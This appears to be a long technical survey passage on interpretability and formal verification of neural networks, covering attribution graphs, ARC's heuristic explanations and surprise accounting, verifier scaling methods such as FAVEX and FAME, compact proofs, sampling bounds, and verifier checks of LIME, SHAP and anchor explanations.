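LIME, SHAP and anchors do not use what happens inside the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to follow the internal steps of language models, which are far larger than any policy discussed so far. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so they trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. The transcoder has millions of units, but only a hundred or so are active on any one word. Many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or the start of an acronym.

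Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*. The best replacement for a small 18-layer language model predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded words that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for a larger one, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

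A replacement that agrees half the time is a weak basis for explaining the original. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model. They measure what the transcoder gets wrong at each layer and add it back as an explicit error term:

$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell}$$

Here y^ℓ is the true output of the MLP in layer ℓ, ŷ^ℓ is the transcoder's version, and e^ℓ is the error. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization at the values they have on that prompt. The result gives exactly the original's output, and the total input to each unit t is now a simple sum:

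$$h_t = \sum_{s} a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the activity of an earlier node s and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to t. An *attribution graph* draws each term of these sums as an arrow. The arrows start from the words of the prompt, the active units and the error terms, and lead eventually to the predicted word.

In one case, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one from each of the last three words of the name. Each path passes through units that promote the first letter of its word, and the paths meet at a unit that promotes "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of what the graph explains.

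The exact match holds for one prompt and is true by construction. Suppose a transcoder for the toy car had a unit for speed but none for distance. At (3,2), N computes 2v − d = 4. The speed unit contributes 6 and the error term contributes −2, so the graph gives the right total and the right decision. But it doesn't show that the −2 came from the distance. If the distance increases to 3, the error term stays frozen at −2 and the graph still predicts braking, but N does not brake.

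The size of the error terms therefore matters a great deal. Ameisen and colleagues report a *replacement score*, the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms, and a more lenient *completeness score*, which gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly explained. One of their example graphs had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 for transcoders produced with openly available software for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

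Neither score measures how often the outputs match. On that measure, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for the replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on prompts for studying how AI agents handle memory. The models, transcoders and prompts all differed from those behind the 50% figure a year earlier, so the two figures don't show how much replacement models improved.

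Even a replacement that always gave the right output might compute it differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by switching off units in the original model and comparing the effects on later units with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects perfectly. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers.

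Some graphs also leave out the most important step. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but can't show why the model attended to that word, because the method freezes attention patterns. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals, nearly every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

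In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behaviour. They also complain that researchers often show that an explanation is easy to understand but check less carefully whether it is true of the model, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

Attribution graphs still have two strengths. They can be computed for large models, and the software in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) has run on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also include error terms, which show the reader which parts of the model's computation the explanation leaves out. LIME, by contrast, returns a list of weights even if the model behaves nothing like a weighted sum.

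### Best guesses instead of bounds

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, argues that proof is the wrong target for large networks. In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* called provable guarantees for them "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

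Suppose an analysis of a network leaves out 1,000 small effects, each of which could shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. A proof must allow for all of them pushing the same way, which would shift the output by 10. If their directions are unrelated, the typical shift is about 0.3. The proof can use the smaller figure only if it also shows that the directions are unrelated, and proving that something has no pattern is often extremely hard. For instance, mathematicians expect each digit to appear equally often in π, but nobody has proved it.

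ARC proposes assuming there is no pattern until someone points one out, and making the best estimate on that basis. It calls the result a *heuristic explanation*. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation can be revised. If someone discovers that the 1,000 effects do push the same way, the estimate has to change.

To judge such explanations, ARC introduced *surprise accounting*. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin that lands heads carries one bit. The score is

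$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}$$

and lower is better. The first term counts everything the explanation had to notice or assume, which stops people from winning by adding detail.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight on-off inputs. It looks random, yet outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each of the 256 outputs now carries only 0.415 bits of surprise.

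| What the explanation has noticed | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps by itself, but together with the swapped ANDs and ORs, it shows that the bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half. The last gate outputs true if either half is true, so it always outputs true. The best explanation here is also a proof, but the explanation in the second row removes more than half of the surprise without being one.

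ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies the method to a trained ten-parameter network that finds the smaller of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation uses 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 to compare pairs of coefficients, and 22 for two pairs that turn out to be almost equal. Almost nothing remains unexplained, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no more than the bits of selection that training applied to it, and thinks this network plausibly qualifies.

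The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and has not succeeded. Bassan and colleagues used proofs to explain larger networks, including a TurtleBot network with 1,024 weights between its two hidden layers alone. ARC is trying to explain why a network succeeds as often as it does, which is harder than explaining which inputs forced one decision. Even so, ARC's results give little support to the idea that dropping proof is enough to explain large networks.

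ARC has since put less weight on surprise accounting. It now aims to estimate how often a network does something by analysing its structure, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this would matter for rare disasters. If a disaster requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the three chances separately with about three million runs.

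This estimate depends mainly on the assumption that the three events are independent. If they share a hidden cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A proof that did not establish independence could show only that the probability is at most one in a million.

ARC's best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units. They calculated the means, variances and higher-order statistics of each layer from those of the layer before, without running the networks on any inputs. With the same amount of computation, their estimates of the average output had, in some cases, less than a hundredth of the squared error of sampling.

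Training adds structure that such a calculation would miss unless the structure were identified separately. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, admitted in 2026 that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director estimated a chance of about 10% that it would achieve its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

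ARC also no longer expects people to read the explanations. They could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, because they are meant as input to an algorithm that estimates how often the network fails. An investigator might learn from one that a car crashes once in a billion journeys, but not why a particular crash happened.

### What a repair requires

Advocates of formal methods reply that people want explanations mainly so that they can fix things. A developer debugging a network has to find the part responsible for a failure, change it, and check that the change does no harm elsewhere. These steps involve claiming, for every input in some domain, that the failure never occurs without this part, that it can't occur after the repair, and that everything else stays the same. A verifier can prove such claims, which no number of samples or attribution graphs can do.

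Suppose the toy car's developer wants N to obey P's rule, "brake whenever v is at least 3 and d is at most 4", and lowers N's threshold from 4 to 2. This corrects N's decisions in the two states where it broke the rule. A verifier checking for other changed decisions would find seven, including the one at (1,0), where the car now brakes at speed 1. Those changes may be harmless or even welcome, but the developer needs to know about them and might not find out from recorded journeys.

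This argument depends on keeping the domain small, so its proponents aim for many partial explanations, each exact within its own domain. Similarly, engineers can prove that one routine in a web browser uses memory safely without proving that the browser never crashes. Proponents do not expect to reduce a whole transformer to one readable program. Nor do they hope to prove that a large language model will never produce anything harmful, since nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough and there are too many possible inputs. Some would also redesign the attention mechanism, because current verifiers handle it badly.

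Researchers who accept explanations without proof also concede several points. Ameisen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that a replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. ARC accepts that new evidence can overturn a heuristic explanation, and it values proofs about small networks as a starting point for its own methods.

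An attribution graph is often the best available account of why a model with billions of weights gave a particular answer, and developers can use it to decide which part of the model to change. The graph can't show that the change is safe. To prove that, they would have to find a domain that includes the failure and is still narrow enough to define and check. Nobody can list every disguised request for malware the way Somani could list every prompt that his proof covers.

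## How large a network the proofs can cover

A verifier could answer any question about the toy car by checking all 60 states, but it cannot check every possible input to a network that reads handwritten digits. A small greyscale image has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, which allows about 10^1,888 different images. The verifier has to use the network's weights to prove claims about huge sets of images at once, and the computation this takes limits which networks a proof can cover.

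### Where the cost comes from

Most networks that verifiers handle well use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

If we knew which ReLUs had positive inputs, the network would reduce to weighted sums, and we could quickly search for a counterexample with linear programming. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs and 10³⁰ for 100.

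Verifiers avoid most of these patterns by *branch and bound*. They first calculate rough limits on the network's outputs over the whole set of inputs. If these limits rule out a different decision, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into two cases, and calculates tighter limits for each. On a hard query, the cases can keep doubling until time runs out. The leading tools in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, rely on rough limits of this kind, which a graphics processor can calculate quickly for thousands of cases at once.

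Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, as Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If there is no counterexample, the evidence is the full tree of cases the verifier examined. The verifier can save this tree for an independent program to check, which protects against bugs in the verifier, but the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller network, together with a proof that the result carries over to the original. They have not measured how much this saves.

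Explaining a decision takes many such queries. The deletion algorithm needs one for each feature, or 784 for a digit image with 784 pixels. Finding a minimum explanation can take exponentially many, because 784 pixels have 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets. Explaining several steps of a policy at once also multiplies the size of the network. For example, a TurtleBot network with 64 hidden neurons becomes one with 512 over eight steps.

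The amount of computation needed for program search depends mainly on the length of the program. If each position can hold any of 20 symbols, there are 3.2 million candidates with five symbols and about 10 trillion with ten. The size of the network has little effect, because the search only runs the network to collect examples. Verma and colleagues could therefore imitate a driving network with more than 1,800 units. Network size does matter when proving that the program agrees with the network everywhere, because the verifier then has to analyse the network as well.

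### Decision trees and global explanations

Decision trees are much easier to explain than networks. To check whether some fixed features force a tree's decision, a computer goes through every leaf that gives a different decision and looks for a test on the path to it that a fixed feature fails. If it finds one for every such leaf, the features are sufficient. This check takes time roughly proportional to the size of the tree, so finding a minimal explanation is quick even for Bastani and colleagues' tree with 9,757 nodes.

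Finding a minimum explanation is hard even for a decision tree. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete for decision trees and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks. The neural network problem would probably remain hard even if a verifier could answer every query instantly, because there would still be too many sets of features to try.

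These results concern *local* explanations, which cover one decision. A *global* sufficient set contains enough features to determine the decision in every state. Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz proved in 2024 that finding the smallest global set is easier than finding the smallest local one, for both networks and decision trees.

Although a global claim covers more states, one query per feature is enough to find the smallest set, because the order in which the algorithm frees features makes no difference. Suppose that neither of two features can ever change the decision by itself, in any state. If every combination of values is possible, changing both amounts to changing one and then the other, so together they can't change the decision either. In a single state, the order does matter. At (0,9), the algorithm can free the toy car's speed or its distance, but not both.

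For a model that is a single weighted sum, like N but with many on-off inputs, finding a smallest local explanation is instead easier than finding out whether an input ever matters. A computer can find the explanation by freeing the inputs with the least effect first. To find out whether an input ever matters, it may have to search for a combination of the other inputs that brings the sum close to the threshold.

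The global answer is also less informative. For N it is {v, d}, because each feature matters for some inputs. For a digit classifier it would probably include most of the pixels, which wouldn't help someone asking about one image.

### Explaining larger image classifiers

Recent attempts to explain larger networks have mostly used image classifiers, not policies. These attempts also let each freed pixel change by at most ε, usually on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

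*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the network before querying it. The method merges neurons that behave similarly on the inputs in question, such as several whose outputs are all close to 1, and tracks the largest error this could cause. The reduced network then gives a range for each class's score instead of a single number. If the lowest possible score for the chosen class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the fixed pixels force the decision in the original network too.

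When the ranges overlap, the algorithm runs the original network on a counterexample from the reduced one. If the original also changes its decision, the pixel has to stay fixed. If not, the counterexample came from the merging, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time. In the worst case it returns to the full network, so the final explanation is minimal for the original.

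For a network with seven layers of 200 neurons, this cut the average time per digit from 208 seconds to 122. For a traffic-sign network with about 600,000 weights, it cut the time from 6.5 hours to 2.8. Anchors took about half a second per digit, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient.

The domains were very small. For a CIFAR-10 image classifier, Bassan and colleagues set ε to 0.001 because the network was not very robust. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so the proof would cover no other image that such a file could store.

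*FAME*, a method by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), saves time by freeing many pixels together. It can't simply free every pixel that passes a separate test, because two features may each be safe to free alone but not together. Instead, it calculates a limit on how far each pixel could push the decision towards another class. It can free a set A of pixels if

$$\max_{i\neq c}\Big(b_i+\sum_{j\in A}c_{i,j}\Big)\le 0$$

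where c is the chosen class, b_i is an upper limit on how far class i is ahead of it before any pixel changes, and c_{i,j} is the most that pixel j could add.

In the toy car example, N brakes when 2v − d − 4 is at least zero, and at (0,9) this quantity is −13. Freeing the speed could add 10, and freeing the distance could add 9. Either alone leaves the total below zero, but together they could raise it to 6, so FAME would free one and keep the other fixed. With hundreds of pixels, it first frees those that could add the least, recalculates the limits for a smaller set of possible changes, and repeats.

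For a small traffic-sign network, FAME took 7.4 seconds per image, compared with 185 seconds for the best earlier method, and fixed slightly fewer pixels. It also explained decisions of ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network on which the earlier method ran out of time or memory. The main stage took 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The complete method adds a last step that can only free more pixels, but Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241 for it, so the two averages probably cover different images.

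FAME's explanations are minimal only relative to the approximate bounds it uses. A stronger verifier might show that more pixels can be left out of an explanation, but no exact method has finished computing a minimal explanation for ResNet-2B.

### When the verifier runs out of time

The largest networks in this work are those that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tested in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. Their algorithm, FAVEX, switches between freeing pixels in batches and freeing them one at a time, and can reuse cases that the verifier split in earlier queries. It starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to changing the decision in the previous search, and alters only the newly freed pixels. FAVEX was up to 16 times faster than an earlier binary-search method on small networks, but at most about twice as fast on the largest.

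They also changed the rule for timeouts. The usual rule is to keep a pixel fixed if the verifier times out on its query. On their largest network, this took four hours per digit and produced an explanation of 452 pixels. The verifier found no counterexample for any of them, so some or all might have been unnecessary.

FAVEX instead marks such a pixel as *unknown* and lets it vary in later queries. This gives the verifier more ways to change the decision, so it finds counterexamples more easily. For the same network, the explanation grew slightly to 457 of the 784 pixels, but the verifier found counterexamples for 207 of them and left 249 unknown. Fixing both groups provably forces the decision. The average time fell to 74 minutes for a digit and was 109 minutes for a CIFAR-10 image.

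A counterexample under this rule is weaker evidence that a pixel is necessary, because the unknown pixels could also vary. In a worked example by De Palma and colleagues, one feature that the old rule frees is listed among the most important under the new rule.

| Method | Images | Size of network | ε | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging neurons | digits | 1,400 neurons | 0.01 | 2 minutes |
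| Merging neurons | traffic signs | about 600,000 weights | 0.01 | 2.8 hours |
| FAME, main stage | CIFAR-10 | up to 2,048 units per layer | 0.008 | 32 minutes |
| FAVEX | digits | about 230,000 ReLUs | 0.25 | 74 minutes |
| FAVEX | CIFAR-10 | about 230,000 ReLUs | 0.063 | 109 minutes |

The times come from different computers, and the last two rows average only three images each. FAVEX's times are also a poor guide to how running time grows with network size, because the verifier had a 60-second limit per query. The share of unknown pixels is more informative. For digits, it rose from 37% of the explanation on a network with about 25,000 ReLUs to 55% on the one with 230,000. For CIFAR-10, it fell from 54% to 36%, but ε was twice as large for the larger network, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

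### From classifiers to policies

FAVEX's largest network has about 3,600 times as many neurons as the TurtleBot policy. It also has many more inputs, which determine the number of queries. A driving policy with 29 sensors would need at most 29 queries per decision instead of 784. Explaining one decision of a policy with a few thousand ReLUs may therefore already be feasible, at least for small ε.

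Networks from ordinary policy training may be much harder to verify than the large FAVEX networks and ResNet-2B. Researchers trained the large FAVEX networks to resist small changes in a way that verifiers can prove, and ResNet-2B's training also aimed at resisting them, while ordinary policy training rewards good decisions. De Palma and colleagues also point out that ReLU networks without feedback are among the easiest to verify, and that other designs will need better verifiers.

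The claims also differ in scope. A TurtleBot explanation lets a freed laser reading take any value in its range and can cover eight decisions in a row. A FAVEX explanation lets a freed pixel in a CIFAR-10 image change by about 6% of its range and covers one decision. An investigator asking whether a car would have braked at any other distance needs a claim about the full range, and the image results don't show that such a claim can be proved for a large network.

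### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

All these methods use general-purpose verifiers that use no information about how a particular network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network's mechanism could reduce the computation a proof needs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs.

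They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore usually wins. They used this in proofs of different lengths:

| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
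| Also use how attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row relies on a property of one-layer attention. Take the input 50, 12, 31, 7. If the model is right on every input made only from the largest number (50), the last number (7) and one of the others, it must also be right on the original input. Checking these simpler inputs takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every input, and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

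The shortest proof also avoids checking every combination of three numbers. It considers two numbers at a time, which loses information. Suppose the model's margin is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and we find the worst case of each part separately:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\big[f(x,y)+g(y,z)\big]\;\ge\;\min_{x,y}f(x,y)+\min_{y,z}g(y,z)$$

The right-hand side may use different values of y for f and g, which no real input could do. If g hardly depends on z, we can move its average over z into f, so that most of the effect of y is in one place. Without this step, the proven accuracy was 34.9% instead of 70.2%. To use it, someone has to understand the model well enough to know that g hardly depends on z.

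For proofs of the same type, the limit also tended to be closer to the true accuracy when the explanation was better, meaning that the model's attention followed the simple rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism, because a good explanation should give a short proof and a tight limit.

### How small errors add up

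The method works poorly where the explanation is incomplete. Several matrices together determine how much attention each number gets. When Gross and colleagues simplified these matrices one by one, each simplification caused only a small error. The errors did little harm in the real model, but the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy limit trivial.

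More layers would probably make this worse. Suppose each layer could triple an error but normally leaves it about the same size. After ten layers, a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for an error 59,049 times as large as the original.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of the problem in an MLP, which the earlier transformers lacked. Their network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They showed that its 512 neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. This let them bound the approximation error by going through the neurons once, without running every pair of numbers.

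The proven limits on the error were between 48% and 70% of the quantity the MLP approximates, while the true errors were between 3% and 5%. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate the cancellation without much computation, so their proof could not use it. The limits also cover only the MLP, not the accuracy of the whole network.

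ARC, which supported the work on compact proofs, produced a heuristic explanation of the same model for finding the largest number. The explanation estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its results were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were.

### Results that would settle the question

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be easier to verify, so proofs may still be able to cover large networks. FAVEX already proves properties of networks with too many ReLUs to check every on-off pattern.

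Explaining an ordinarily trained policy with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs would be convincing evidence that proofs scale, provided that freed inputs can take any realistic value, few features remain unknown, and the time grows roughly in proportion to the network's size. For compact proofs, the equivalent would be proving an accuracy within a few percentage points of the true figure for a network with many layers, using a small fraction of the computation needed to run every input.

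The opposite conclusion would be well supported if the share of unknown features kept rising with network size however long the verifier ran, or if proven accuracy fell towards zero as layers were added, even in networks that researchers understood well. A theorem that typical trained networks have no short proofs would be stronger evidence still. A failed attempt alone would not be enough, because a better verifier might succeed.

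Part of this would be easy to test now by training FAVEX's largest network in the ordinary way and raising the limit on each query from one minute to an hour. If that settled most of the unknown pixels, faster computers would help a great deal; if not, verifiers would need a better method.

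## Whether agreement on tested states holds on untested ones

When a network is too large for a verifier, the main evidence for a program or an explanation is that it agreed with the network on every tested state. How strongly this is evidence of agreement on other states depends on how the tester chose which states to test.

Suppose the program and the network disagree on a fraction p of states, and the tester draws n states independently. Each draw misses the disagreements with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n miss them is

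$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$$

This is below δ whenever p is more than ln(1/δ)/n. A tester who sees no disagreement can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 300 samples with no disagreements limit the rate of disagreement to about 1%. A limit of one in a million takes about three million samples. The 49,189 Breakout states on which Goworek and colleagues found perfect agreement would give a limit of about one in 16,000 if they were independent draws. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible states, so testing remains possible when these are too large for proof. But with a 1% limit, a policy that makes 1,000 decisions on each journey could still disagree with the program about 10 times per journey on average.

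The formula also assumes that the tester settled on the program before drawing the samples. A synthesiser tries many programs and keeps one that fits, and among millions of bad programs one may fit by luck. If the search could have returned any of M programs, the limit becomes

$$p \le \frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With five symbols, each chosen from 20, M is 3.2 million. The 300 samples only limit the disagreement to 6%, and a 1% limit takes about 1,800 samples. Each extra symbol adds about 300 to that number, so a short program that fits many examples is less likely than a long one to fit them by luck. The tester can also draw 300 fresh samples after the search instead.

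### States from the same journey

People who test policies seldom draw states independently. They run the policy and record what happens, so each state follows from the one before.

Suppose a driving program disagrees with its network in every foggy state and no others, and one journey in 20 is foggy. If all journeys are equally long, the rate of disagreement is 5%. A tester who records 300 states from ten journeys has a 60% chance of meeting no fog. In that case, a tester who treated the states as 300 independent samples would report a rate of at most 1%. Taking one state from each of 300 journeys would almost certainly reveal the disagreement.

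Counting journeys instead of states solves this problem. If 300 independently chosen journeys contain no disagreement, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of all journeys chosen the same way contain one. If only ten journeys are tested and none contains a disagreement, the limit is about 30%.

### When the inputs change

Either limit holds only for the distribution the samples came from. If some states become up to ten times as common as they were in testing, a 1% rate of disagreement can rise to 10%. The samples give no limit for states that could never have come up in testing. Replacing the network with the program can itself change which states come up and how often, which is why Verma and colleagues also recorded the program's laps.

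Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, demonstrated the problem with small transformers, not policies. They trained two-layer models to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer attends, as researchers often do before they interpret a model, by keeping only four dimensions. On new strings with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model still made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

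A different simplification, which forced the model to attend to a single position, matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. Predicting the original's performance on new strings from this simplified model would have given an overestimate, whereas the previous one would have given an underestimate.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps tended to be larger when a prediction depended on using one feature precisely, as in matching a bracket, than when several nearby clues pointed to the answer. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests one reason. The researchers simplified a small network by keeping only the directions in which its internal numbers varied most.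 With two directions, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on a hard one. If few test inputs depend on the hard feature, the two-direction simplification will look nearly perfect.

### Checking sampled explanations with a verifier

LIME and anchors also generalise from a sample of inputs. When a model is small enough for exact methods, researchers can check whether the features in an explanation guarantee the decision.

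Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. One classifier, which sorted animals into groups, labelled a pit viper a reptile. The anchor for this decision was that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The toad in the same data set also has none of these, but the classifier labelled it an amphibian.

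They then checked an explanation for every distinct record in five larger data sets. They let LIME choose as many features as a proved explanation contained.

| What the classifier predicts | Features in a minimal explanation | Features in an anchor | Anchors that do not force the decision | LIME explanations that do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Income | 4.2 | 2.8 | 80.5% | 61.3% |
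| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 4.4 | 2.2 | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 6.0 | 3.3 | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Credit risk (Germany) | 9.0 | 2.2 | 99.7% | 85.3% |

Both methods did well only where one or two features were usually enough to guarantee the decision. For German credit risk, an anchor typically included two features, but guaranteeing the decision took about nine.

An explanation fails this test if it has a single counterexample. Anchors are meant to hold only for most inputs, and nearly all of the anchors tested may have done so. The counterexample may also be an impossible combination of values. When Yu and colleagues excluded such combinations in one set of tests, the share of correct explanations was mostly above 80% for SHAP, 60% for anchors and 40% for LIME. The great majority of the correct explanations still included unnecessary features.

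Impossible combinations are a less convincing explanation for failures with image classifiers, because the verifier considers only slight changes to the pixels. Bassan and colleagues, whose method merges neurons to speed up proofs, found that anchors guaranteed the decision for 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than the 25% for digits. For SIS, another sampling method, the figures were 6%, 0% and 22%. SIS also took more than twice as long on digits as the method with proofs.

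### An error that sampling cannot remove

SHAP has another problem that would remain even if it tried every possible input. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0.

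When both inputs are 1, the first alone forces the output, and the second is irrelevant. The model's average output is 0.75. Fixing the first input raises this to 1, fixing the second raises it to 1.25, and fixing both gives 1. The exact SHAP scores are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25) = 0$$
$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25$$

In one constructed example, the only input that matters gets a Shapley score of zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already proved, also with constructed examples, that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. These examples show that exact scores can mislead, but not how often they do. Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but basing the value of each set of features on the logical definition of an explanation instead of the average output.

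Researchers have rarely had exact scores to compare with SHAP's estimates, except on toy networks or other kinds of model. The algorithm of Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, sorts the subsets of features into groups and uses a verifier's techniques to limit how much adding feature i could change the output within each group. The exact score must then satisfy

$$\sum_{B}\Lambda_B\,\underline{\Delta}_B \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_{B}\Lambda_B\,\overline{\Delta}_B$$

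where Λ_B is the total weight that Shapley's formula gives to the subsets in group B, and the two Δs are the lowest and highest possible changes. Splitting the groups brings the two sides together, and eventually they meet at the exact score. The method can handle far more subsets than direct enumeration, although it can still take exponential time. It gives researchers a standard for measuring SHAP's sampling error, but in the two-input example it would correctly return zero for the input that forces the output.

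### Circuits that match on three images

Claims about circuits usually rest on samples too. Researchers switch off the rest of the network and check that the circuit's outputs are still similar to the full network's on some test inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier to find circuits for which this agreement provably holds under small changes to those inputs.

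Their first guarantee is

$$\forall z \in Z:\; |N_C(z) - N(z)| \le \delta$$

where N_C is the network with everything outside circuit C set to zero, and Z contains every input within ε of three chosen images. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier searches for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than δ.

Both versions of their algorithm start with the whole network and go through its components in turn, removing each one if the circuit still passes the test without it. The sampling version tests only the three images, and the proving version tests all of Z. They ran both on three image classifiers and on TaxiNet, the closest of the four to a policy, which uses runway images to guide a taxiing aircraft. Each component was a single neuron in the digit network and a filter in the others. A filter is a group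 of neurons that detects one pattern across the image.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuits that agree throughout Z | Average size: sampled | Average size: proved | Time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits | 31 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
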